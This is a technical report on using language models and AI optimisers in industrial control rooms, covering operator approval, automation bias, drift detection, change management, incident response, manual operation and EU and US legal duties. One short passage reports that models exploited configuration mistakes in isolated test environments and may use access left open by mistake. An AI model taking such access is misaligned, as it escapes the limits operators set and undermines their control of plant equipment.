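CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, but they do expect the models to be used, mainly on the business side. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved.

Researchers who favour using language models in control rooms accept much of this. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues call the models unsuitable as direct controllers. They want an outside check on every proposal, and they want interlocks and safety instrumented systems to stay in place. Du and Chan likewise describe the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals while a fast, proven controller keeps the process stable.

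Du and Chan go further and treat a hallucination as a disturbance of limited size, like a cold delivery of raw material, so that engineers can use existing control theory. An invented number, unlike the temperature of a delivery, has no natural limit, so this approach needs a request gate that rejects values outside a fixed range. Even with that range, Du and Chan consider the lack of formal stability proofs the field's main open problem.

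The main disagreement is about who approves an action. In *From Detection to Action*, a program approves it and the system carries it out. This makes the design constrained autonomous, although researchers often describe such a model as supervised. The argument for this approach is that a program applies the same checks every time, while an operator facing dozens of alarms may be slow or wrong. The argument against it is that the program can use only the modelled faults and the information in its database, while an operator can also hear a pump rattling or phone the technician who repaired it yesterday.

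Operating decisions and safety decisions are also hard to separate. Cutting the feed to a hot reactor is an ordinary operating step, but wrong advice about it may force the safety instrumented system to act. The plant should therefore include recovery advice in its hazard analysis, even if the supplier describes the product as an assistant for operators.

The published evidence supports using a language model to find procedures, explain alarms and propose steps that an operator has time to check. It does not yet support carrying out those steps automatically, because the best result is 78 successes in 80 simulated runs covering eight known faults. It also does not support giving a language model any part in a safety function.

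The plant should enforce a model's advisory role in the connector, with an account that can only read. An instruction such as "never change a setpoint" is not enough, and a model may also use access that someone left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models made use of configuration mistakes in the isolated environments where the company tested them, although this compromised no outside system.

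## Operating the system: human approval, drift, changes and manual fallback

Many of the safeguards in the previous sections depend on an operator to accept or refuse recommendations. That operator works eight-hour shifts, looks after several machines and may have seen hundreds of good recommendations in a row. The plant's materials, sensors and software also keep changing. After commissioning, the owner therefore has to keep checking the operators' reviews and the model, and make sure the plant can still run without the AI.

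### When approval is a real safeguard

An operator who approves recommendations needs enough time to check each one. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the request should lapse. If the software counts a missing response as approval, the system acts autonomously whenever the operator is busy.

The operator also needs evidence from outside the AI system. If a screen shows a proposed setpoint next to the AI's own temperature forecast, both come from the same model and will agree even when both are wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

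Operators must be able to refuse a recommendation in practice as well as under the written procedure. They will refuse less often if they can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to justify each refusal, or if a manager asks about lost output every time they refuse.

Finally, operators need practice rejecting wrong recommendations, which a reliable system rarely makes. The plant can provide this practice by deliberately including wrong recommendations in simulator training. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a 2025 study of emergency medicine, used this design, giving each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. The plant should count both the wrong recommendations that operators accept and the correct ones they reject. A crew that catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

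If any of these conditions is missing, the system should be treated in the hazard analysis as acting alone. To count as a protection layer, approval must also meet the same independence rules as an operator's response to an alarm.

### Too much trust and too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. An operator may act on wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The second error is harder to notice in a control room because there is no recommendation to question.

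Recent experiments suggest that people also make the opposite mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether participants overlooked problems that the AI had missed.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists worked with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The AI improved their performance overall, but automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an effect. Time pressure may have made the errors more severe by drawing the pathologists' answers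 closer to the AI's wrong ones.

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their own work. This is mildly encouraging for experienced operators, but none of these results comes from a night shift in a control room.

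CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An operator who no longer adjusts a vessel by hand may also gradually become worse at judging whether a proposed adjustment makes sense.

### The formaldehyde control-room experiments

An early test of AI advice to plant operators used a simulated factory that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports 47 participants, although its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. It describes the participants as non-expert students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms.

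Both groups had procedures on the screen. One group also had a suggestion box that showed the cause of a fault, the steps to take and sometimes an exact control value. Each participant handled three faults in scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes. The researchers recorded control actions, eye movements, pulse and skin responses. They used questionnaires to measure workload and situational awareness (how well participants understood what was happening in the plant).

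The group with AI reacted and recovered faster, set off fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the plant's final condition was about the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that participants with AI looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures, so they may have done less independent checking.

The paper reports conflicting results for situational awareness and overall performance. Its detailed analysis reports that both were worse with AI, but the abstract and conclusion report higher situational awareness, and the discussion reports better overall performance. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of faster responses with AI, but not of better understanding.

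*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed analysis from the same project, with 92 participants in four groups. The 87 whose data were analysed were mostly chemical engineering students, and their mean age was 25. The first group had basic alarms and paper procedures, and each later group received one more kind of support. The two studies may share participants, so they should not count as independent evidence.

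| Support added | Two simpler faults | Reactor fault with an alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm prioritisation | Fewer alarms in one, otherwise little difference | Fewer participants let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in one | No clear gain |
| AI suggestions | Faster reaction and recovery in both, better outcome in one | More alarms acknowledged, but no significant gain in errors or consequences |

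In the alarm flood, when operators most needed help, alarm prioritisation reduced errors, but adding AI suggestions did not clearly reduce them further. The evidence for prioritisation is fairly weak because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests on that comparison, so one or two could look significant by chance. They could also have missed a real benefit from the AI, since each of the last two groups had only 21 people. Even so, a plant with a cluttered alarm list should probably fix the list before buying an AI adviser.

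The AI can add to the alerts that operators must handle. If an operator needs two minutes to deal with each alarm and 20 arrive in ten minutes, 15 will still be waiting at the end. Alerts that need no prompt action, such as a suggestion for a slightly better setpoint, belong on a separate screen that stays silent during an upset.

Neither experiment tested whether operators would refuse bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's values as optimal and used deviations from them to measure participants' performance. A study in which experienced operators sometimes receive wrong advice during an alarm flood would be much more useful for deciding how far to rely on operators' approval.

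### An approval budget

Suppose an operator at the resin plant receives 40 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and needs three minutes to check each one. That takes two hours, a quarter of the shift. If the plant connects more vessels and the recommendations double to 80, checking them takes four hours. An operator who still has only two hours can spend 90 seconds on each.

The number of errors that get through can grow faster than the number of recommendations, because operators have less time to check each one. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong. At 40 recommendations per shift, operators have three minutes for each and catch 80% of the errors, so an average of 0.4 out of two get through. At 80 per shift, they have 90 seconds for each and catch only 60%, so an average of 1.6 out of four get through, which is four times as many. The catch rates are illustrative, and a plant can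 measure its own on the simulator.

Recommendations also tend to arrive in bursts. If cooling water warms up and ten arrive within a few minutes, the operator needs half an hour to check them, and the last ones will be based on old readings. Each recommendation should expire after a fixed time, say ten minutes.

The plant can reduce the load before recommendations reach the operator.

| Type of recommendation | Number | Treatment | Operator's time |
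|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature changes under 0.2 °C | 20 | Suppress | None |
| Outside fixed limits or based on stale data | 6 | Reject automatically | None |
| Several vessels affected by the same cause | 24 | Group into 8 decisions | 40 minutes, at 5 minutes each |
| All others | 30 | Review separately | 90 minutes |

This reduces the review time from four hours to two hours and ten minutes. The software must discard suppressed recommendations, because applying small changes without asking would give the optimiser authority that nobody approved. It should group only changes with the same cause and direction, and the operator must be able to refuse the change for one vessel without refusing it for all of them. The AI's confidence score is a poor basis for suppressing or approving recommendations, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong recommendation about a material that was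 not in its training data.

The request gate should run its checks before the operator sees a request and again after approval. The first check avoids wasting the operator's time, and the second catches anything that changed during the review.

If there are still too many recommendations, the plant can run the optimiser less often or on fewer vessels. It could also let the optimiser act without approval within a narrow range, after a proper hazard analysis. That may be safer than an approval step in which the operator clicks "accept" 80 times a shift without looking.

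### What to monitor

Operators are often too busy with the process to notice the AI system slowly getting worse, so the plant should name an engineer to review the measures below. The triggers are illustrative.

| Measure | When to check | Trigger for the resin vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | Every request | Cooling water at 24 °C, when training data covered 8–20 °C |
| Sensor disagreement | Every request | The two probes differ by over 0.5 °C for ten minutes |
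| Prediction error | When the true value is known | The control chart described below |
| Override rate | Weekly, for each shift | Under 1% or over 15% |
| Rejected requests | Daily | Three in a row, or twice the usual weekly number |
| Near misses | After each event | Only one safeguard stopped a harmful recommendation |

Range checks can miss an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values. The model's training data may include cold raw material in winter and warm cooling water in summer, but never both on the same day.

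The true value can take a long time to arrive. An operator sees a vessel's temperature within minutes and a laboratory viscosity result within the hour, but a forecast of July sales can't be checked until the end of July. If a maintenance model predicts failures 30 days ahead, a decline in its accuracy may take months to become clear. For these slower outputs, the engineer has to rely more on input ranges and sensor checks.

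An override rate alone does not show whether operators are refusing the right recommendations. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, an operator who refuses only the wrong ones and an operator who refuses 5% at random both have an override rate of 5%. The engineer could therefore check 50 approved and 50 refused recommendations each month against what happened afterwards. A very low rate may mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking its recommendations. Planting errors on the simulator can help to distinguish the two.

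Staff need to report near misses even when the batch was fine. If an operator rejected the recommended 86 °C only because a colleague happened to mention a sticking valve, the plant was lucky. Staff will stop reporting such cases if doing so leads to blame.

### Drift after a raw-material change

A control chart plots a measurement over time against limits based on a period of normal operation. Here it plots the optimiser's prediction error for each batch, which is the highest measured temperature minus the highest predicted temperature. During normal operation, the average error was zero and the standard deviation (the typical spread) was 0.4 °C. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, or ±1.2 °C.

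The plant then switches to a raw material that reacts faster, and the vessel runs about 0.6 °C hotter than predicted. Most individual errors remain within the limits, so the engineer also keeps a running sum, known as a CUSUM:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + error − 0.2)

Subtracting 0.2 °C (half a standard deviation) keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. A sum above 2.0 °C (five standard deviations) signals drift.

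| Batch | Material | Error (°C) | Running sum (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | Old | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | New | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | New | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | New | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | New | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 7 | New | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The sum signals drift at the fifth batch of new material, although no error has reached 1.2 °C. On average, the running sum detects a lasting shift of this size in about six batches, whereas waiting for a single error above the limit takes about 15. The engineer needs a second sum for errors in the other direction. Together, the two sums give a false signal about once every 465 batches, or every four months at four batches a day. These figures assume that errors are independent and normally distributed.

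The plant should decide what each signal leads to before it starts using the chart.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Either sum exceeds 1.0 °C | The optimiser needs operator approval for every change, and an engineer checks the probes and the material |
| Either sum exceeds 2.0 °C, or a single error exceeds 1.2 °C in either direction | The vessel returns to conventional control, and the optimiser continues in shadow operation |
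| The safety instrumented system trips, or the probes differ by over 1 °C | The vessel returns to conventional control at once, without waiting for the chart |

The first trigger will also occur by chance every week or two, so responding to it has to take little effort. In the example, the sum first exceeds 1.0 °C after batch 6, so the optimiser would need approval during batch 7 and lose control after that batch. It should not regain control just because the next few errors are small, since the vessel is now running at different setpoints.

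The engineer has to find the cause before correcting the model. If residue on a probe caused the errors, retraining on its readings would build the fault into the model. A faster-reacting material also changes the threshold for switching to the backup. In the earlier runtime-assurance example, it increased the worst-case temperature rise between checks from 3 °C to 5 °C, which lowers the threshold from 88 °C to 86 °C, only one degree above the optimiser's ceiling.

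The purchasing department knew about the new material before the first batch and should have told the engineers, who could have switched the optimiser back to operator approval in advance. The chart is mainly for detecting changes that nobody reports.

### Managing changes to the AI and the plant

Process plants already have a procedure called management of change, in which engineers review a change before anyone makes it. A plant that uses AI needs to extend this procedure to changes that may look like routine software work.

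| Change | How it can go wrong | Retest before use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | The new training data includes three weeks with a faulty probe | Replay recorded upsets, then run in shadow operation |
| Vendor update | The same readings now produce different setpoints | Compare old and new outputs on the last 500 requests |
| New sensor | It reads 0.5 °C higher than the old one in the same liquid | Run both sensors together for several batches |
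| Altered limit | The optimiser moves the vessel to the new limit within hours | Update the hazard analysis and test requests just inside and outside the limit |

Suppose a plant compares a model's outputs before and after a vendor update on the same 500 cases, and 460 match within 0.1 °C, 34 differ by up to 0.5 °C and six differ by more. An engineer can examine those six. If they all come from the start of a batch, the average difference would have hidden a problem with that stage. The plant can't retest a change it doesn't know about, so the contract should require the vendor to announce updates and let the plant delay them.

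Urgent security patches leave less time for testing. The plant can disconnect the AI, install the patch and run on conventional control until the retest is complete. It can't do this if it has come to depend on the AI, which is another reason to maintain the fallback.

Temporary changes need an expiry date. If an engineer widens a limit for a two-day trial and then goes on holiday without restoring it, the optimiser will keep using the wider range until someone notices.

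The version record should cover everything that affects the output, including the model file, the dates of its training data, the code that prepares its inputs, the gate's rules and limits, the controller program and the sensor calibrations. If the plant replaces a probe and retrains the model in March, then reinstalls the February model after a fault in April, that model will receive readings from a probe it was not trained on. Engineers therefore need to restore a matching set of components, or go back to conventional control if the old probe is gone. They should practise the rollback on the spare controller and time it.

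### Responding to an incident

When staff suspect that an AI system has been giving harmful outputs, they often won't know whether the cause is a fault, drift or an intruder, but the first steps can be the same in all three cases.

1. Make the process safe. The operator switches the vessel to its fallback and checks the temperature on an instrument that the AI doesn't use.
2. Isolate the AI. Staff block its account at the request gate and close any vendor session, but leave its computer running, because switching it off can destroy evidence in memory.
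3. Preserve the records. Someone copies the AI's inputs and outputs, the gate's log and the controller programs before anyone restarts or reloads anything. The staff at the smaller Polish heat plant lost their controllers' logs by restoring the equipment first. If the process can't wait, safety comes before evidence.
4. Find every past output that is still in force.
5. Run without the AI until an engineer has explained the cause, then repeat the relevant commissioning stages before giving it back any control.

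Step 4 is easy to forget, because isolating an AI system does not undo what it has already done.

| Past output | Where it may still have an effect | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | The controller, or a request waiting at the gate | Compare each setpoint with the recipe and clear the queue |
| Demand forecast | Purchase orders, or a tanker on its way | Check open deliveries against the space in the tanks |
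| Inspection verdict | Parts in the warehouse or with a customer | Hold everything inspected since the last good reference check |
| Remaining-life estimate | Inspection dates that the software postponed | Restore the original dates and inspect overdue machines |
| Written advice | Shift notes, or procedures that someone edited | Find the copies and correct them |

The search should go back to the last time independent evidence showed the system was working, which may be well before anyone noticed the problem. If the last good check was on Monday morning and staff isolated the AI on Thursday morning, the vessel made about 12 batches in between. The laboratory needs to test all of them, even if the latest one looks normal.

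### Running without the AI, or by hand

A plant that loses its optimiser usually returns to ordinary control loops, which still adjust the valves automatically. Losing the central control system is much harder to handle, because operators then have to run the process by hand. An attack that starts in an AI system's network connection could cause either loss.

Few practitioners are confident that their plants could run by hand for long. SANS (2026), which sells cybersecurity training, presented its annual survey of industrial control security on 10 November. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners believed their sites could safely run critical processes by hand beyond 48 hours. Another 34% thought they could do so in part, and 40% did not know. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) gives the same figures.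 These are self-assessments, so the share of sites that could do it may be higher or lower.

Even 48 hours may not be enough. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the survey involved 8 to 30 days of downtime for a facility or system, and another 11% involved one to three months.

Security executives were more optimistic in a separate, smaller survey, though they were asked a different question from the practitioners, so the results aren't directly comparable. All who answered expected production to continue if business IT were fully compromised, 38% of them indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. But according to Zorz, only 58% of the executives' incident exercises required plant managers and frontline operators, the people who would have to run the plant, to take part.

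SANS found in its 2023 survey that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. Having such a plan is a much easier test than two days of safe production by hand, so the drop to 15% does not show that plants have become worse at running this way.

Crews can practise running without the optimiser and lose little production time. Suppose the resin plant has five crews and makes 120 batches a month in one vessel, and the optimiser saves nine minutes per batch. If each crew runs one batch a month without it, the plant loses 45 minutes of vessel time. The plant can also compare those five batches with the others to check whether the optimiser still saves nine minutes.

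Operators need a separate drill for running the plant by hand, in which they read local gauges, move valves themselves and keep records on paper. They should try it first with water or another harmless liquid. The drill may show that one operator can safely manage only two vessels. A plant with six vessels and two operators on the night shift would then have to shut down two vessels, and the operators need to know in advance which two and how to stop them safely. The drill should include newer staff, because 68% of respondents to the 2026 survey said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

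## Meeting legal duties on machines, plants and connected products

The law requires some of the tests, change records and drills described so far. In the European Union, separate laws cover machines, AI and cybersecurity, with start dates from 2024 to 2028. In the United States, the main workplace rule for hazardous chemical processes dates from 1992 and applies whether or not a plant uses AI.

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
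|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | National laws under NIS2, the directive on the cybersecurity of organisations |
| 11 September 2026 | The duty to report exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and the latest date for AI requirements in machinery law |

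### Who owes what

Four parties usually share the duties, although one company can fill several of the roles.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Machine maker | Assess the machine's risks, show that it meets the safety requirements, keep the technical file and sign the declaration of conformity |
| AI supplier | Meet its contract, and take on a manufacturer's duties if it sells a safety component or connected product under its own name |
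| Integrator | Take on the maker's duties for a line if it joins machines so that they work as one |
| Plant operator | Give workers safe equipment and training, secure the plant's networks, and analyse process hazards |

A company can have a manufacturer's legal duties even if it doesn't sell machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, counts companies that build a machine for their own use as manufacturers. It also treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. A company whose engineers link a robot, a press and a conveyor into one automated cell may therefore have a manufacturer's duties for that cell.

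A company also becomes the manufacturer if it makes a "substantial modification", which can be purely digital. The original maker must not have planned the change, and the change must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either extra measures for stability or strength, or new protective devices that involve altering the existing safety controls. For example, if a factory adds a model that speeds up a press, and workers then need a light curtain wired into the press's safety controls, the factory has substantially modified the press. If the faster cycle only requires more training, the modification is not substantial, but the factory, as an employer, must still assess and control the extra risk.

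### How the AI rules for machinery moved

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems and include risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. Under the original plan, some AI in machines would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in Section A products, but for Section B products they have to come through the law governing the product.

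The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that Parliament or the Council can block. The acts must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that by another two, so the Commission would need to adopt the acts by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

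Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the AI Act. If a high-risk system complies with standards that the EU has formally listed for that purpose, authorities must presume it meets the AI requirements in machinery law. The presumption doesn't cover the rest of the machine, such as its guards and brakes.

The change covers only machinery. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain in Section A, so an AI safety component in a resin reactor could fall directly under the AI Act from August 2028.

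The other concerns suppliers. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That duty doesn't apply to AI in machinery, and the European Union did not include it among the rules the Commission must carry over. A machine maker that needs a supplier's test results or list of known failures has to get them by contract.

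### Safety components and self-evolving behaviour

Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product belongs to a category that requires third-party assessment. The second condition is met even if the maker can avoid that assessment by following listed standards. The UK government sets out this test in a memorandum reproduced in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), because EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland.

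An AI system counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of assistance, optimisation, automation or quality control are exempt, but an optimiser whose failure would endanger someone still counts, whatever the supplier calls it. The Machinery Regulation's narrower definition covers components, including software, that a company sells separately to perform a safety function.

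A notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, carries out the third-party assessment. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the categories. For those in Part A, a notified body must always take part. For those in Part B, the maker may assess its own product if it fully applies listed standards that cover every relevant requirement. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that Part B products otherwise need a notified body too.

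Part A includes safety components and systems built into machines if they ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For a built-in system, the assessment on this ground covers only that system, not the whole machine. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that machine makers considered the meaning of the phrase unsettled. The phrase clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service. It might also cover a frozen model, which stopped learning after training, because machine learning produced its behaviour. The Commission's guide to the regulation was still a draft in April 2026 and will not be binding. A maker with a frozen model should ask a notified body for its reading before completing the design.

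### A press camera, a maintenance adviser and an optimiser

| System | Safety component? | Third-party assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera model that stops a press when a hand enters | Yes, by purpose | Always if self-evolving, and probably for now if frozen |
| Model that ranks pumps for maintenance | No, unless its failure would endanger someone | Not because of the model |
| Optimiser that writes setpoints | Depends on what a wrong setpoint could do | Depends on the equipment it controls |

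The camera is the clearest case. Part B includes hand-loaded metal presses and devices that detect people. A frozen model might therefore fall outside Part A, but its maker could assess it without an outside body only if listed standards covered all the relevant requirements. In April 2026 the European Commission recorded concerns that existing standards covered AI and cybersecurity only partly. The dispute over "self-evolving" will matter more once standards cover all those requirements.

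The maintenance adviser is ordinary assistance software as long as a technician still inspects the pumps. Its legal position is less certain if the plant uses it to cancel brake inspections on a press, because a missed fault could then injure someone. Even if the adviser isn't high-risk, the plant must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it, though the European Union doesn't require it to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

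DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts software that only saves energy with software that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. The law firm considers the first unlikely to be safety-related if its failure only wastes energy. A reactor optimiser falls between the two because it is meant to save money, but a wrong setpoint could burst the vessel. The legal text does not specify whether an independent safety system that would prevent the accident affects the optimiser's classification. The cautious approach is to classify the optimiser as if there were no other safeguards, as in the trace of outputs described earlier, and to record the reasoning.

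The legal duties also depend on the equipment. If the optimiser controls a dryer that isn't listed in Annex I, machinery law does not make it high-risk. If it counts as a safety component of a pressure vessel that needs third-party assessment, the AI Act could apply directly. The plant needs the hazard analysis in either case.

### Whether the change protects workers less

Industry argued that two laws for one machine would mean two sets of paperwork and possibly two assessments. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, a maker should no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. The European Parliament adopted the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*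 (2026).

For products in Section A, the AI Act makes its requirements part of the product's existing assessment, so they don't need a second certificate. It also lets companies combine risk and quality management under both laws. The argument that the laws duplicate each other is therefore weaker than it sounds, although makers would still have had to follow two sets of requirements and standards. Machinery law can now adapt the AI requirements to machines.

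Writers from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) criticise these changes in an August 2026 article in Social Europe. They describe a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. They object that AI protections for such machines will now wait for an act nobody has seen, and that standards can explain a legal requirement but cannot replace a missing one. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" would exclude systems like the forklift's brakes. The definition's final wording reduces that risk because it includes any AI system whose failure would endanger people.

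The regulation that moved machinery also postponed the AI Act's product rules from August 2027 to August 2028 for every product in the annex, so the move itself caused little of the delay. Machinery will be delayed further only if the Commission misses its deadline. If it does, the high-risk AI rules will apply to pressure equipment but not to machinery.

Social Europe also goes too far in saying that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, the regulation requires self-evolving control systems to stay within their defined task and movement space and to allow the recording of safety decisions, with the data kept for a year. These records would help explain the forklift accident, but they exist to prove conformity to the authorities, and drivers and safety representatives get no right to see them.

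The UK government expects few machines to meet the high-risk test now, so the outcome matters mainly for future products. The strongest part of the unions' case is their demand for a public timetable, because manufacturers are already designing machines they will sell in 2028.

### Cybersecurity duties for makers and plants

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on a single day, with no period in which manufacturers can choose between them, according to TÜV Nord's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The regulation adds a requirement that connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer of a machine that accepts setpoints from a cloud optimiser therefore has to consider what a faulty or malicious setpoint could do.

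The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including controllers, gateways and AI software installed on site. ABB's *What machine builders need to know about the EU Machinery Regulation* explains that machinery law deals with cyber risks that affect safety, while the Cyber Resilience Act covers security more broadly.

Since 11 September 2026, makers who learn that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product have had to report it within 24 hours and give more detail within 72 hours. This includes products sold before that date. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. Makers must also supply security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product, normally at least five years, and state when support will end. Many industrial controllers stay in service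 for longer than five years, so a buyer should compare the end of support with the planned life of the machine. The 2027 rules might have prevented the default passwords that attackers used at the Polish wind farms, but they don't apply to equipment already in service unless someone substantially modifies it.

Machine makers asked the Commission to postpone the machinery cyber rules until December 2027. CECIMO, the machine-tool industry's association, complained in *Simplification priorities for the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that makers would have to adapt their products twice in less than a year, with standards arriving only in late 2026. IBF Solutions reports that the industry estimates the cost at over €1 million per platform. It also reports the ETUC's objection that makers have long known about the hazards of remote access. In April 2026, the Commission foresaw no delay. The Council of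 the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), the text agreed that June for a separate set of amendments, contains no postponement either, so makers should plan for the rules to apply from January 2027.

NIS2 applies to organisations that use such products. It covers many manufacturers with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets, in sectors such as chemicals, food, machinery, electronics and vehicles. These companies must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and prepare to keep operating during an incident. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be held liable for failures. Companies must also send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Each country writes NIS2 into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline, so companies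 have to check the national version.

One attack can trigger both sets of deadlines. If an intruder uses an unknown flaw in an optimiser to stop a resin plant, the optimiser's supplier reports the flaw and the plant's operator reports the incident. The contract should specify whom each calls first, because either may learn of the problem days before the other.

### Process safety management in the United States

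The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes with more than set amounts of listed hazardous chemicals. It also covers processes with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or certain flammable liquids, with exceptions for some storage tanks and fuels. The rule counts connected vessels as one process, so two vessels that each hold 4 tonnes of such a liquid would exceed the threshold if a pipe joined them, although each would be below it alone.

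For a covered process, the employer must carry out a hazard analysis using a recognised method such as HAZOP. The team must include an employee with experience of that process, so a supplier cannot do the analysis alone. The analysis must consider human factors and what happens when controls fail, so it covers both the optimiser and the operator who approves its setpoints. The employer must update the analysis at least every five years.

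The employer must review any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before making it, rather than waiting for the five-year update. The review must document the technical basis, the effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who authorised it. Affected workers need training before start-up. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which meets the same design specification.

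Installing an optimiser or widening its range clearly counts as a change, while moving a setpoint within limits the team has already analysed is normal operation. Retraining is less clear, because a learned model has no complete specification and an employer will struggle to show that the new version is a replacement in kind. It is safer to use the change procedure each time the model is retrained.

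Equipment inspections must follow the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice, whatever a maintenance model predicts. The US Environmental Protection Agency has similar rules to protect people outside the site. In the EU, the Seveso III Directive covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances.

### The evidence an operator should hold

The plant should be able to produce the following records without asking a supplier. Items on EU or US law are relevant only where that law applies.

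- **Register of AI outputs**, with the purpose the supplier states, the worst result of a failure and the reason for each classification: the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.
- **Declarations of conformity and instructions for each machine**, with the notified body's certificate where one is required: the employer's duty to provide safe equipment.
- **A signed decision on every modification**, explaining whether it is substantial: the Machinery Regulation.
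- **The maker's evidence of how the machine behaves when the AI is wrong or unavailable**, and how updates are controlled. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* lists both among the questions makers should answer: the employer's risk assessment.
- **Supplier contracts** covering known failures, test access and notice of new versions: the machine maker's duties if the plant becomes the manufacturer, and supplier security under NIS2.
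- **Training records for staff who use AI**: AI literacy under the AI Act.
- **An inventory of connected products**, with the end of support and a contact for reporting flaws: NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act obliges makers to supply this information for new products from December 2027.
- **Cyber risk measures approved by senior managers**, and results of a drill that tests the 24-hour warning: NIS2.
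- **The current hazard analysis**, including each AI output that can affect the process, with proof that the plant acted on its recommendations: US process safety management.
- **Change records**, with the model version, operating limits, authorisation and training completed before start-up: US process safety management.
- **Inspection and test results for safety equipment**, with the basis for each interval: US process safety management.
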